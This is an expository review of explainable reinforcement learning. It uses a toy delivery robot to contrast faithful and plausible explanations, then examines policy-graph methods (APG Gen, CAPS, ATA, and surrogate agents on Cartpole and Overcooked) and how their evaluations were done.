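# Explaining the actions of sequential decision-making agents, and testing the reasons given

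## Agents, reasons and what makes a reason faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The agent acts, the situation changes, it receives a number as reward, and it acts again. Unlike most image classifiers, it has no examples labelled with the correct answer to learn from. Training usually produces a large neural network that turns each situation into an action without giving a reason. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to supply the reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found that researchers do not yet agree even on how to sort the methods.

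### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It has four parts, ⟨S, A, R, p⟩: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either a single action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each action, π(a | s).

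The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the same sum with the first step fixed:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

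In an invented example, a delivery robot has a parcel on board and a low battery. If it sets off now, it has a 30% chance of arriving and earning 10; otherwise it gets stranded and earns nothing. If it charges first, it earns nothing now but is certain to deliver at the next step and earn 10. With γ = 0.9, Q(Deliver) is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and Q(Charge) is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Charging is therefore the better action, and all of its value comes from the future delivery.

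One action is harder to explain than one image label, mainly because the reasons for an action can depend on what happens later. If a classifier finds a cat in a photo, whatever evidence it used is in the photo. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) contrasts this with a chess move that can be explained in three ways: it captures a rook, it removes the piece defending the king, or it prepares a checkmate. All three explanations can be true, and they differ only in how far ahead one looks. Other agents may also interfere, part of the world may be hidden, and there is often no single correct action to check an explanation against.

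### Cause and purpose

"Why did the robot charge?" has two good answers of different kinds. One is that its battery reading was low, and its policy maps a low reading to Charge. The other is that it charged so that it could deliver the parcel afterwards. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) traces the distinction to Aristotle's efficient cause, the thing that brings a change about, and final cause, the end that it serves. For example, a pen contains ink because someone filled it (efficient cause) and because pens are for writing (final cause).

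For a trained agent, it matters whether an explanation gives an action's cause or its purpose. The policy computes the action from the present state, so a complete causal account of one action needs only the input and the network. Future rewards are relevant because earlier training rewarded the network for acting this way. Some agents also compute Q-values as they run, and these forecasts of future reward are then part of the cause. But a statement of purpose can also be an observer's guess. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, warn that people who watch an opaque agent tend to read human motives into it. They argue that finding an action's purpose requires looking at the trajectory around it, meaning the states and actions before and after, and they propose numerical measures of intention for this.

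People like explanations that refer to purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 participants short animated driving scenes, 14 in all, and asked them to explain what one car did. Another 382 people rated the answers, and preferred those given to a question about the car's goal over those given to a question about what would have changed its behaviour. They also rated an explanation higher the more purpose they saw in it. The explainers referred to mental states just as readily when they were told the car was self-driving. Earlier experiments had favoured explanations of what would have changed the outcome, but they used very simple algorithms, such as one that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit.

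Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish two similar counterfactuals. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" alters the cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" alters the action and so gives its purpose. They asked only for counterfactuals that alter the cause, so the low ratings are not evidence against explanations that alter the action, and ratings of any kind do not establish what made a car stop.

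Miller adds that people seldom ask just "why P?" They usually ask "why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected, and they accept one or two causes out of many. That Elizabeth was hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either. Similarly, "the battery was low" explains why an agent charged rather than delivered, but not why it charged at this station rather than the next.

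### One robot explained in three ways

Suppose the robot's policy is simple enough to write down. Each of three facts counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the robot chooses Charge over Deliver when

3 × (battery low) + 0.5 × (rain) − 2 × (parcel on board)

is above 0. In the state (1, 1, 1), with a low battery, rain and a parcel, the score is 1.5 and the robot charges. Researchers who write a post-hoc explanation, one made after training for an agent that nobody built to be readable, cannot see such a formula. Here it is in plain sight, so anyone can check the explanations against it.

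One family of methods marks the inputs that influence the output, usually in a picture called a saliency map. The simplest way to measure this influence is to set each input to 0 in turn and see how far the score falls.

| Fact set to 0 | New score | Fall in score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | −1.5 | 3 | Deliver |
| Rain | 1 | 0.5 | Charge |
| Parcel on board | 3.5 | −2 | Charge |

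The battery matters most. The parcel has a negative number because it influenced the robot towards delivering. A map that shows only the size of each effect would mark the parcel as the second most important input, and a viewer could easily mistake it for a reason to charge.

Another family of methods looks for a counterfactual state, an altered version of the present one in which the agent would act differently. In the table, the smallest such edit is to change "battery low" from 1 to 0, and no other single edit changes the action. The explanation is then "had the battery not been low, the robot would have delivered".

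The remaining family groups detailed states under a few concepts. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "battery low", which splits the robot's eight states into two groups of four. The robot charges in every state with a low battery. In the other group it delivers in three states and charges in one, when it rains and there is no parcel (score 0.5). The resulting policy graph has two nodes. The robot charges with probability 1 at the "battery low" node and, if the four states in the other group are equally common, delivers with probability 3/4 at the other node. The edges also record which node follows each action. If charging leads from "battery low" to the node where the robot mostly delivers, a reader can begin to see what charging is for, which neither the saliency numbers nor the counterfactual edit shows.

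The saliency numbers and the edit each explain one choice in one state, so researchers call them local explanations. The graph is a global explanation because it describes the whole policy, though a reader can also look up a single state in it. The graph is easy to read because it leaves out detail, showing only "3/4" where the policy has a rainy exception. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a general tension between reliability and readability, since the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, and the most readable one might be a misleading simplification.

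### Faithful, plausible, useful

The field usually takes its terms for this problem from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a computer's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

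Usefulness is also a separate property, as one of their invented examples shows. A system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

A faithful reason may be a bad one. Towers recounts the fourth game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. At move 79, the program's internal evaluation put its chance of winning at 70%. By move 141 that estimate had dropped below 20%, and the program resigned. A faithful account of its play in between would have had to cite the mistaken estimate. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification for much the same reason. A justification shows why a decision is good and need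 not describe how it was reached.

The robot shows how an unfaithful reason can remain consistent with a lot of evidence. Suppose it works in a town where its battery is low exactly when it rains. The logs then contain only four of the eight states. One person who studies the logs proposes that the robot charges because it is raining, and another proposes that it charges because its battery is low.

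| Battery low, rain, parcel | In the logs? | Robot | "Charges when it rains" predicts | "Charges when battery is low" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | Deliver | Deliver | Deliver |
| 0, 0, 1 | yes | Deliver | Deliver | Deliver |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | Charge | Charge | Charge |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | Charge | Charge | Charge |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | Charge | Deliver | Charge |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | Charge | Deliver | Charge |
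| 0, 1, 0 | no | Charge | Charge | Deliver |
| 0, 1, 1 | no | Deliver | Charge | Deliver |

Both rules predict every logged action, and another year of logs from the same town would not separate them. Changing the rain or the battery level on its own does. If the rain stops in state (1, 1, 1), the robot still charges. If the rain continues but the battery is filled, it delivers. The rain explanation is wrong in both cases. Of the four states outside the logs, it is right in only one, (0, 1, 0), while the battery explanation is right in three. That one state shows that rain has a small effect on the robot, so it would also be false to say that the robot ignores the weather.

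Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption fails on the town's logs, and it is doubtful even when all eight states are available. A lookup table with eight rows would match the robot in every state, yet it would contain no weights and no sum. No experiment on inputs alone could distinguish the two, so someone would have to inspect their internal workings.

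Newer experiments on trained models support the same conclusion as the toy. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments in a controlled setting with a shortcut, a misleading cue that a model can exploit instead of the intended evidence. Some training methods made the explanations more plausible but improved their faithfulness to the model less consistently. Another method could make a model more robust to shifts in the shortcut while making its explanations less faithful. So a plausible explanation is not good evidence that the explanation is faithful, and nor is a robust model.

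### Ways of testing a reason

Researchers who test explanations of agents mostly rely on some mix of these:

- Fidelity: build a surrogate, a simple readable policy that imitates the agent, and count how often both act alike.
- Intervention: change a fact in the state, or a part of the network, and see whether the action changes as the explanation predicts.
- Known ground truth: set up the agent so that the right answer is known beforehand, and compare the explanation with it.
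- Simulatability: give people the explanation and have them predict what the agent does in new states.
- User ratings: ask people how satisfying or convincing they find the explanation.

People's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that even studies of agents that involve people commonly favour self-reported impressions. They would rather have participants predict the agent's next action or pick its goal from a list. For the goal task, researchers write several different reward functions and train one agent on each, so they know what each agent learned to pursue. Predicting the next action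 is easier to arrange, but participants may guess it without the explanation, and the explanation must not reveal it.

There is some dispute over whether prediction tests faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, builds a test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. The observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, once with the explanation and once without, and the test measures the gain in accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness, but by this they mean how well people do their own task with the system's help. They list predicting the system itself among the ways of measuring fidelity. How useful such a test is depends on the choice of new cases. For example, someone who believes the rain explanation will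 predict the robot perfectly as long as every new case comes from the same town.

Interventions avoid that problem by creating the missing cases, at a price. The edited input may be unlike anything in the agent's training, and its reaction may then owe more to the strangeness of the input than to the missing fact. A tester also has to decide what the explanation claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine this for methods that score or select input features. Write s for the model's score and R for the selected features. Two common criteria are

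comprehensiveness = s(everything) − s(everything except R)

sufficiency = s(everything) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the score should fall when the reason is removed. Sufficiency should be low, because the reason alone should be enough to keep the score up. For the robot in state (1, 1, 1), "battery low" has a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of −1.5, while "rain" has 0.5 and 1, so the battery is the better reason on both criteria. A third criterion, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in score that the saliency numbers predict and the actual change. The signed numbers 3, 0.5 and −2 predict the effect of every edit to this robot's state exactly, so their infidelity is 0. If the parcel's number loses its minus sign, removing the parcel alone produces an error of 4, or 16 when squared.

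The criteria agree only because the robot's score is a simple sum. They disagree for a robot that charges if its battery is low or if an operator has recalled it, with a score of 1 for charging and 0 otherwise. When both conditions hold, the low battery alone is enough to make the robot charge, so "because the battery is low" has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible. But without the low battery, the recall would still send the robot to the charger, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible.

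Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In their view, no criterion is the true one, because "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation claims or which comparisons are relevant to it. Both have to be decided by how the explanation will be used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, argues that nobody observes the decision process directly, that every test is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and that how to validate the proxies is an open problem. The second robot illustrates the ambiguity in "faithful". An engineer who wants to stop it charging needs to know what the action depended on, and "because the battery is low" would lead her to replace the battery while the recall order still stood.

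## Grouping states into an abstract policy graph

The delivery robot's two-node graph was easy to draw because "battery low" was an obvious predicate. With thousands of states and no obvious predicate, it is harder to decide which facts should define the nodes. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) automates this choice with APG Gen, an algorithm that produces an Abstract Policy Graph. It needs the policy, an estimate of each state's value, and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Training usually produces all of these. APG Gen doesn't use the network's internals, so it works with any training method, but the policy has to be deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same state.

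### From transitions to nodes

APG Gen works on binary features, each recording a fact about a state as 0 or 1. If the agent's inputs aren't binary, a person has to write binary features for APG Gen, while the agent keeps using its own inputs.

Ideally, a node would hold states from which the agent takes the same actions at every later step. Checking that directly means averaging over all possible futures, which takes a lot of computation. Topin and Veloso use value instead, because it is already an average over futures under the agent's policy. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it can fail. For example, two quite different routes of equal length have the same value.

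1. It discards every transition in which the current policy would have acted differently (old training data contains many of these) and sorts the rest into one group per action.
2. In each group, it computes how important each feature is for the value.
3. It picks the group with the highest importance found anywhere. If that number exceeds a threshold ε, it splits the group in two by that feature and recomputes the importances in both halves. It repeats this until nothing exceeds ε.
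4. Each remaining group becomes a node. The probability on an edge is the share of the transitions from its starting node that end in the other node. An extra node stands for the end of the task.

The importance measure is called FIRM, for Feature Importance Ranking Measure. For a binary feature f in a group c, it is

I(f, c) = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here q₀ is the average value of the states in the group where the feature is 0, q₁ is the average where it is 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group with each setting. The root is largest, at ½, when the group divides evenly. A feature with the same setting throughout the group gets an importance of 0. The algorithm compares importances by their absolute values.

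Each split fixes one more feature within each half, so a transition can pass through at most as many splits as there are features. This limit keeps the worst-case running time quadratic in the number of features and linear in the number of transitions.

### A factory with four items

Topin and Veloso designed a test domain called PrereqWorld, a simplified factory. The agent can hold at most one of each item. Making an item may require other items and usually uses them up. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that produces the final item, which gives 0. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so a state's value is minus the number of steps needed before the final one.

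The smallest example has four items. Item 1 is the goal and requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 is useless. Prerequisites always disappear when the agent uses them, so an agent that starts with nothing has to make item 4, turn it into item 3, make another item 4, and combine items 3 and 4 into item 1.

| Has item 3? | Has item 4? | Agent makes | Value |
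|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | item 4 | −3 |
| no | yes | item 3 | −2 |
| yes | no | item 4 | −1 |
| yes | yes | item 1 | 0 |

Having item 2 makes no difference, so each row stands for two states. Sorting by action puts the first and third rows into one group, "make item 4", with values −3 and −1. If all the states in this group are equally common, the importance of item 3 there is (−3 − (−1)) × √(½ × ½) = −1, which has an absolute value of exactly 1.

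Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest gap in Q-value between the best action and the second best. In PrereqWorld that gap is 1, because a useless action wastes one step. The algorithm splits a group only if an importance is greater than ε. With an even sample, the importance here is exactly 1, so the group stays whole. An uneven sample would lower the importance (to 0.87 if three quarters of the states have item 3). With ε at 0.9 and an even sample, the algorithm would split the group.

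The two settings produce different graphs. At ε = 0.9, the nodes form a line (make item 4, make item 3, make item 4 again, make item 1, end), and every edge has probability 1. At ε = 1, there is only one "make item 4" node, and half of its transitions lead to "make item 3" and half to "make item 1", so the graph shows a random choice even though nothing in the factory is random. The graph also has a loop, because an agent that has just made item 3 returns to the "make item 4" node. From there the graph gives it an even chance of making item 3 again, which the real agent never does. This happens because of a simplification that Topin and Veloso state: the next node depends only on the current node, and not on how the agent got there or which state inside the node it occupies.

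The choice of ε is also based on an error. Topin and Veloso describe the importance of a binary feature as the expected change in value if the feature flips, but the importance is at most half the difference between the two averages, because the root in the formula never exceeds ½. For example, acquiring item 3 changes the value by 2, which is twice its importance.

### What "relevant" means

APG Gen also explains single states. It records which features it split on, and Topin and Veloso call these features relevant for any state in the resulting node. They write that the agent would treat the state differently if a relevant feature changed, but is oblivious to changes in the others. At ε = 0.9, item 3 is relevant for the agent that has nothing, which anyone can check by adding one item at a time.

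| Change to the empty state | Agent makes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | item 4 | −3 |
| add item 2 | item 4 | −3 |
| add item 3 | item 4 | −1 |
| add item 4 | item 3 | −2 |

Only adding item 4 changes the action; adding item 3 does not. Yet APG Gen never splits this group on item 4, because the states were already sorted by action, which left none with item 4 in the group, and a feature with only one value has importance 0. A list made only from the splits would therefore include item 3, which doesn't affect the action, and omit item 4, which does. When Topin and Veloso describe a node in a larger graph, they mention items that all its states share, so they may have added such features another way. Doing that here would add item 4 to the list but leave item 3 on it.

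"Relevant" here means relevant to the expected future, and not necessarily to this action. That meaning suits some questions. A supervisor who wants to know how long the order will take, for example, needs to know whether item 3 is in stock. Item 3 also affects the purpose of the action, because the agent makes item 4 in order to build item 3 if it is missing, and otherwise to finish the job. But the agent makes item 4 in either case, so item 3 is the wrong answer to "what caused the agent to make item 4 now?"

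### Larger factories

The main tests used randomly generated factories with 15 items and 32,768 states each. Each data point covered 100 factories. In one test, APG Gen was given only some of the states and then classified the features of 1,000 states per factory as important or unimportant. Topin and Veloso checked its answers against a ground truth computed for each factory. Over 93% of the classifications were correct with 10% of the states, and 98.7% with 80%, whether or not the factory involved chance. They suspect that the remaining errors came from the order of the splits, because the algorithm always splits on the most important feature first and never revises a split.

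These are good scores for generalising from incomplete records. They would be more informative alongside a trivial baseline, such as calling every feature unimportant, but Topin and Veloso do not give one. They also do not explain exactly how they computed the ground truth. If a feature counted as important whenever it changed the value, an algorithm could score 100% and still name item 3 as a reason for making item 4.

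Topin and Veloso also used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. In factories without chance, the predictions were consistently correct, though they would not be for the four-item example with ε at exactly 1. In factories where the agent sometimes keeps a prerequisite, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps but never dropped sharply. They also built factories with between 32 and 1,073,741,824 states. Each extra item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

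Topin and Veloso computed the policies and values for all of these agents with value iteration, run until the values stopped changing, rather than with a neural network. A network's value estimates contain errors, and APG Gen would split groups of states on those errors as readily as on real differences.

### Labels in plain language

APG Gen identifies the nodes in its graphs by number, which is of little use to non-specialists. *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), by McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), aims to fix this. The user supplies simple statements about the task, such as "the car is moving fast", and CAPS records fewer than 500 steps of the agent acting. It also accepts stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability.

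To form the groups, CAPS uses an existing clustering algorithm, CLTree. It scatters artificial data points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The regions in which the tree finds real points become the clusters. McCalmon and colleagues include each state's action and value in the data, so that states which look alike but lead to different behaviour tend to end up apart. Cutting the tree higher or lower gives a smaller or larger graph. Users can choose the height themselves or leave it to a formula, which picks the height with the lowest total of

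(error in the nodes' values) + (average entropy of the actions in a node) + α × (number of nodes)

Entropy measures how mixed the actions are, and is 0 if every state in the node leads to the same action. α sets how heavily a graph's size counts against it. The value error compares the average value of a node's states with the value implied by the next nodes. As printed, that calculation leaves out the reward for the step itself, so the perfect four-item graph would have an error of 1 at its first node, where the value is −3 and the next node's is −2.

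Unlike an APG Gen node, a CAPS node can contain states with different actions, and its edges then carry a probability for each action. A reader can't tell from "70% left, 30% right" whether the agent chooses at random or whether the node combines states in which it always goes left with states in which it always goes right. This difference matters to someone asking about one particular action.

CAPS labels the nodes last. It includes a statement in a node's label if the statement is true in more than a set share of the node's states. It joins statements that exclude each other, such as "fast" and "slow", with "or", and joins others with "and" if they are strongly correlated. An older method by Hayes and Shah kept only statements that were true in every state, so its labels were often empty. On Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, that method produced no label for one node. The CAPS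 label for the same node rules out very little, since it describes an upright pole on a cart that is moving left or right and is on the left or in the middle.

McCalmon and colleagues count it as an advantage that poorly chosen statements cannot damage the graph, since the clustering never uses them. But this also means that the labels have no connection to what the policy responds to. In the town where the robot's battery is low exactly when it rains, the charging node would be labeled "battery low and raining", which would not show that the rain hardly matters. A later method, *Attention-Based State Space Abstraction*, groups states by the features that the policy attends to. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one group contains states where the decision to accelerate left depends on velocity and not on position.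 This is a claim about the policy that an intervention could refute.

CAPS also outlines some nodes in red as critical, meaning that the agent's choice of action there matters. It marks the 10% of nodes where the policy has the lowest entropy, or is least random. For deterministic agents, it uses the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values instead. Entropy measures how strongly the agent favors particular actions, not how much the outcome depends on its choice. An agent can strongly favor an action when the choice barely matters, or when the action is wrong. Because the cut-off is a percentage, CAPS will mark some nodes as critical even if none of the choices in the graph matter much.

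McCalmon and colleagues measured the graphs' fidelity over about 2,000 steps per task. CAPS matched or beat two earlier kinds of graph in four of five tasks. In the fifth, a simple grid, APG Gen did better by more or less memorising which action goes with which state.

### Reading the graph

To test whether people understand the graphs, McCalmon and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assumed no knowledge of machine learning. Each worker saw one frame of Mountain Car. Separate groups were given a CAPS graph of the agent's policy, an APG Gen graph, a graph made by the method of Zahavy and colleagues (2016), or no graph. The Zahavy method groups states by how close together the agent's network places them. The first task was to find the node that matched the frame. Workers were then told the correct node and asked to name the agent's likely next action. Correct answers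 earned a bonus.

| Graph shown | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's summary reports that people read the policy correctly 80% of the time with CAPS, against 10% with the next best method. Those figures cover only the 20 workers in each condition who took longest to answer. Across all workers, the figures are 70% and 16%, which is still a large and statistically significant difference.

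The cause of the difference is less clear. The two rival graphs had no verbal labels, so workers had to match a picture of a car to a node without a description, and the clustering may have contributed little to the result. The 3% in the first row is also odd, because the car has only three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right, do nothing) and blind guessing should succeed about a third of the time. McCalmon and colleagues picked Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive, and almost everyone's intuition was evidently wrong in the same way. Mountain Car is therefore an unusually demanding test of whether a graph can correct a false expectation.

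The workers' answers show that they could read the graph, and the fidelity measurements test whether the graph describes the agent accurately. Neither result shows that the label on a node is the reason for the agent's action.

### Confidence after "what if" questions

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends CAPS so that users can ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The system forces another action in a critical state, then lets the agent continue under its own policy. It reports how many steps the agent needs and how likely it is to fail. A small neural network trained on around 100,000 examples estimates the likelihood of failure. In the Mountain Car graph, an agent that is high on the left slope and moving left slowly never accelerates, has a 0% chance of failing and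 needs 47 more steps.

These counterfactuals change the action, so they concern its purpose. Forcing the agent to take the other action is a real experiment, and the outcome is evidence of what would probably happen to the agent after that action. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent avoided the action because of that outcome.

Liu and colleagues ran their second user study with students at Wake Forest University, about three quarters of whom knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 3, studied a CAPS graph, and answered three questions about how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail, and what it would do in a given state. They then asked the system up to three "what if" questions and rated their confidence again. One round used Mountain Car and another used Gridworld, a simpler task.

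After the counterfactual explanations, confidence rose for 21 of 44 participants (47.7%) in Mountain Car, fell for 8 (18.2%) and stayed the same for 15. In Gridworld, it rose for 15 of 51 (29.4%), fell for 10 (19.6%) and stayed the same for 26. These results don't match the paper's summary, which says that 68.2% of users became more confident. A share of 68.2% would be 30 people out of 44, which is more than the number whose confidence rose in either task.

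Even the lower figures are hard to interpret. Everyone saw the graph between the two ratings, and there was no group without counterfactuals, so the graph alone may have produced the change. The two ratings also seem to have measured different things, since Liu and colleagues describe the first as confidence in understanding the environment and the second as confidence in understanding the agent's behaviour. People who started at 3, the top of the scale, could not report an increase. In Mountain Car, the average final rating was close to 2.5 whether people started at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some of that convergence would have appeared even if people had chosen their second rating at random.

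Even a cleaner study would not have tested faithfulness, because confidence, like other ratings, measures plausibility. Nobody in the study received a wrong graph. If half the students had seen another agent's graph, a smaller rise in confidence among them would have suggested that they could notice a mismatch. Students who lost confidence also did not necessarily understand less. In Mountain Car, all 8 whose confidence fell answered the questions about failure and the next action correctly, as did the 21 whose confidence rose. On the number of steps, 95% of those whose confidence rose were correct, against 75% of those whose confidence fell, but with only 8 people in the second group, the difference amounts to one or two answers. Losing confidence can also be sensible, for instance if a "what if" question reveals that a student had misunderstood the task.

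### Training an agent to fit its graph

APG Gen and CAPS both leave the agent unchanged, so if its behaviour doesn't divide neatly into groups, the graph has to become either larger or less accurate. *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, changes the agent instead. It builds on the observation that graphs with larger clusters have higher fidelity. It first trains the agent on grouped states, which makes the clusters larger. It then clusters the states so that all those in a cluster lead to the same action, which means that knowing a state's cluster is enough to predict what the agent will do.

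The paper reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, and an average improvement of 35.7% in how accurately people predicted the agent. The agents' rewards remained "competitive".

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same university, describes a way to train agents on grouped states. It divides the range of each input into intervals and gives the network only the interval. For a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, the network receives "position between 0 and 0.2, velocity between 0 and 0.02". Every state in that cell produces the same input and therefore the same action. Jin and colleagues wanted agents whose safety a program could prove by checking a finite number of cells. They found that performance was comparable to ordinary training on four control tasks. Finer cells improved performance, but the proofs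 then required more computation.

For such an agent, a statement like "the exact position within the cell made no difference" is true by construction, because the network never received the exact position. Neither APG Gen nor CAPS can guarantee statements of this kind. But the guarantee covers only the cells, and how the network gets from a cell to an action is as opaque as before. When a later step merges several cells into one cluster, the cluster's description may again mention facts that did not affect the choice of action.

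*Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) also builds the grouping into the agent, by adding a network module that clusters states by meaning during training. With all of these methods, the graph describes the modified agent, which may behave differently from an ordinarily trained one even if both earn similar rewards. If *ATA*'s graphs describe specially trained agents and the rival graphs describe ordinary ones, then part of *ATA*'s gain in fidelity comes from its agents being easier to describe.

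Whether that is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. A company that has not yet chosen an agent can train one this way and deploy it. The graph then describes the agent the company runs, though the coarser inputs may reduce performance. The method does not help an investigator who wants to know why an existing robot drove into a wall, because retraining would produce a second robot with a clearer graph, and that robot might not have hit the wall.

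## Rebuilding an agent from its policy graph

An investigator who cannot retrain a robot can still test a graph of its behaviour by building a second robot that acts only from the graph. If the second robot fails where the first succeeds, the graph is missing something important. The test grew out of a method that predates APG Gen and CAPS. In that older method, a person writes the predicates and a program does the counting.

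### Three questions for a graph

Hayes and Shah introduced the method in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). The program records the agent at work, translates every state into the predicates that are true of it, and counts. If the agent pushed left on 80 of its 100 visits to a node, the graph gives "left" a probability of 0.8 there. Sentence templates then turn the counts into answers to three questions:

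- "What will you do when X?" The program finds the nodes where X is true and reports the most common action.
- "When do you do a?" It lists the nodes where a is the most likely action. In an example that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues repeat, the robot moves north when it has the part and is south of a delivery area.
- "Why did you not do a?" It looks for similar nodes where a is the most likely action and reports which predicates differ.

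The third answer compares only states that the agent visited, so it does not establish a cause, even though it sounds causal. In the delivery robot's town, it could not separate the effect of the low battery from the effect of the rain.

According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hayes and Shah compared the program's descriptions with ones that experts wrote, in discrete, continuous and multi-agent tasks. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao object that an answer can make sense to a person without being related to what the agent does. They wanted a check that didn't depend on experts.

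### Balancing a pole from the graph

Climent and colleagues ran their check on Cartpole, a task in which a pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical for 200 steps. They trained deep Q-network (DQN) agents, which estimate the Q-value of each action, and recorded 2,000 runs of each agent. They described the states with ten predicates, such as "pole falling left" and "cart near the middle". At every step, the surrogate looked up the policy-graph node for the current state and took the action the original agent had most often taken there.

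The first surrogate let the pole fall, or drove off the track, in a large share of its runs. Climent and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned to use a situation the predicates could not express, in which the pole leans to one side but stays there because of the moving cart's inertia. The surrogate worked after they added the predicates "stuck left" and "stuck right". As defined in the paper, these apply only when the pole's speed is exactly zero, which hardly ever happens in a continuous simulation, so the working version presumably allowed some tolerance. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that having people check the sentences may not be enough.

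The full comparison covered 105 agents, which had trained for between 10,000 and 70,000 steps.

| What chooses the action at each step | Runs that reach step 200 |
|---|---|
| The original agent | 78.65% |
| The graph | 78.16% |
| Agent or graph, at random | 72.95% |
| Agent or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
| A random action | 0% |

The third row is the most informative. Replacing half of the agent's actions with random ones ruins its performance, while replacing half with the graph's actions lowers performance by about six percentage points, so the graph's actions are at least compatible with the agent's. But two competent controllers with different habits might also perform well when their actions are mixed.

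The near-tie in the first two rows overstates how closely the surrogates matched the original agents. For agents with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the surrogates succeeded in more than 80% of runs, whereas the originals stayed below 80% at every length of training. For the averages to be level, the surrogates of the longer-trained agents must have done worse than their originals. Individual runs also differed a lot. When agent and surrogate started from the same situations, the rank correlation was only 0.26 for their average cart movements and 0.55 for their pole movements. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy and may not explain every instance precisely. This seriously limits its use for explaining a single action.

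### Two cooks in a kitchen

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper that applied the test to a task with two agents. The task is Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a grid-shaped kitchen. Three onions in a pot become soup after 20 time steps. A cook then collects the soup with a dish and carries it to a serving area. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, or stay put. Whichever cook does the work, both receive 3 points for putting an onion in a pot or taking a dish, 5 for taking soup and 20 for delivering it.

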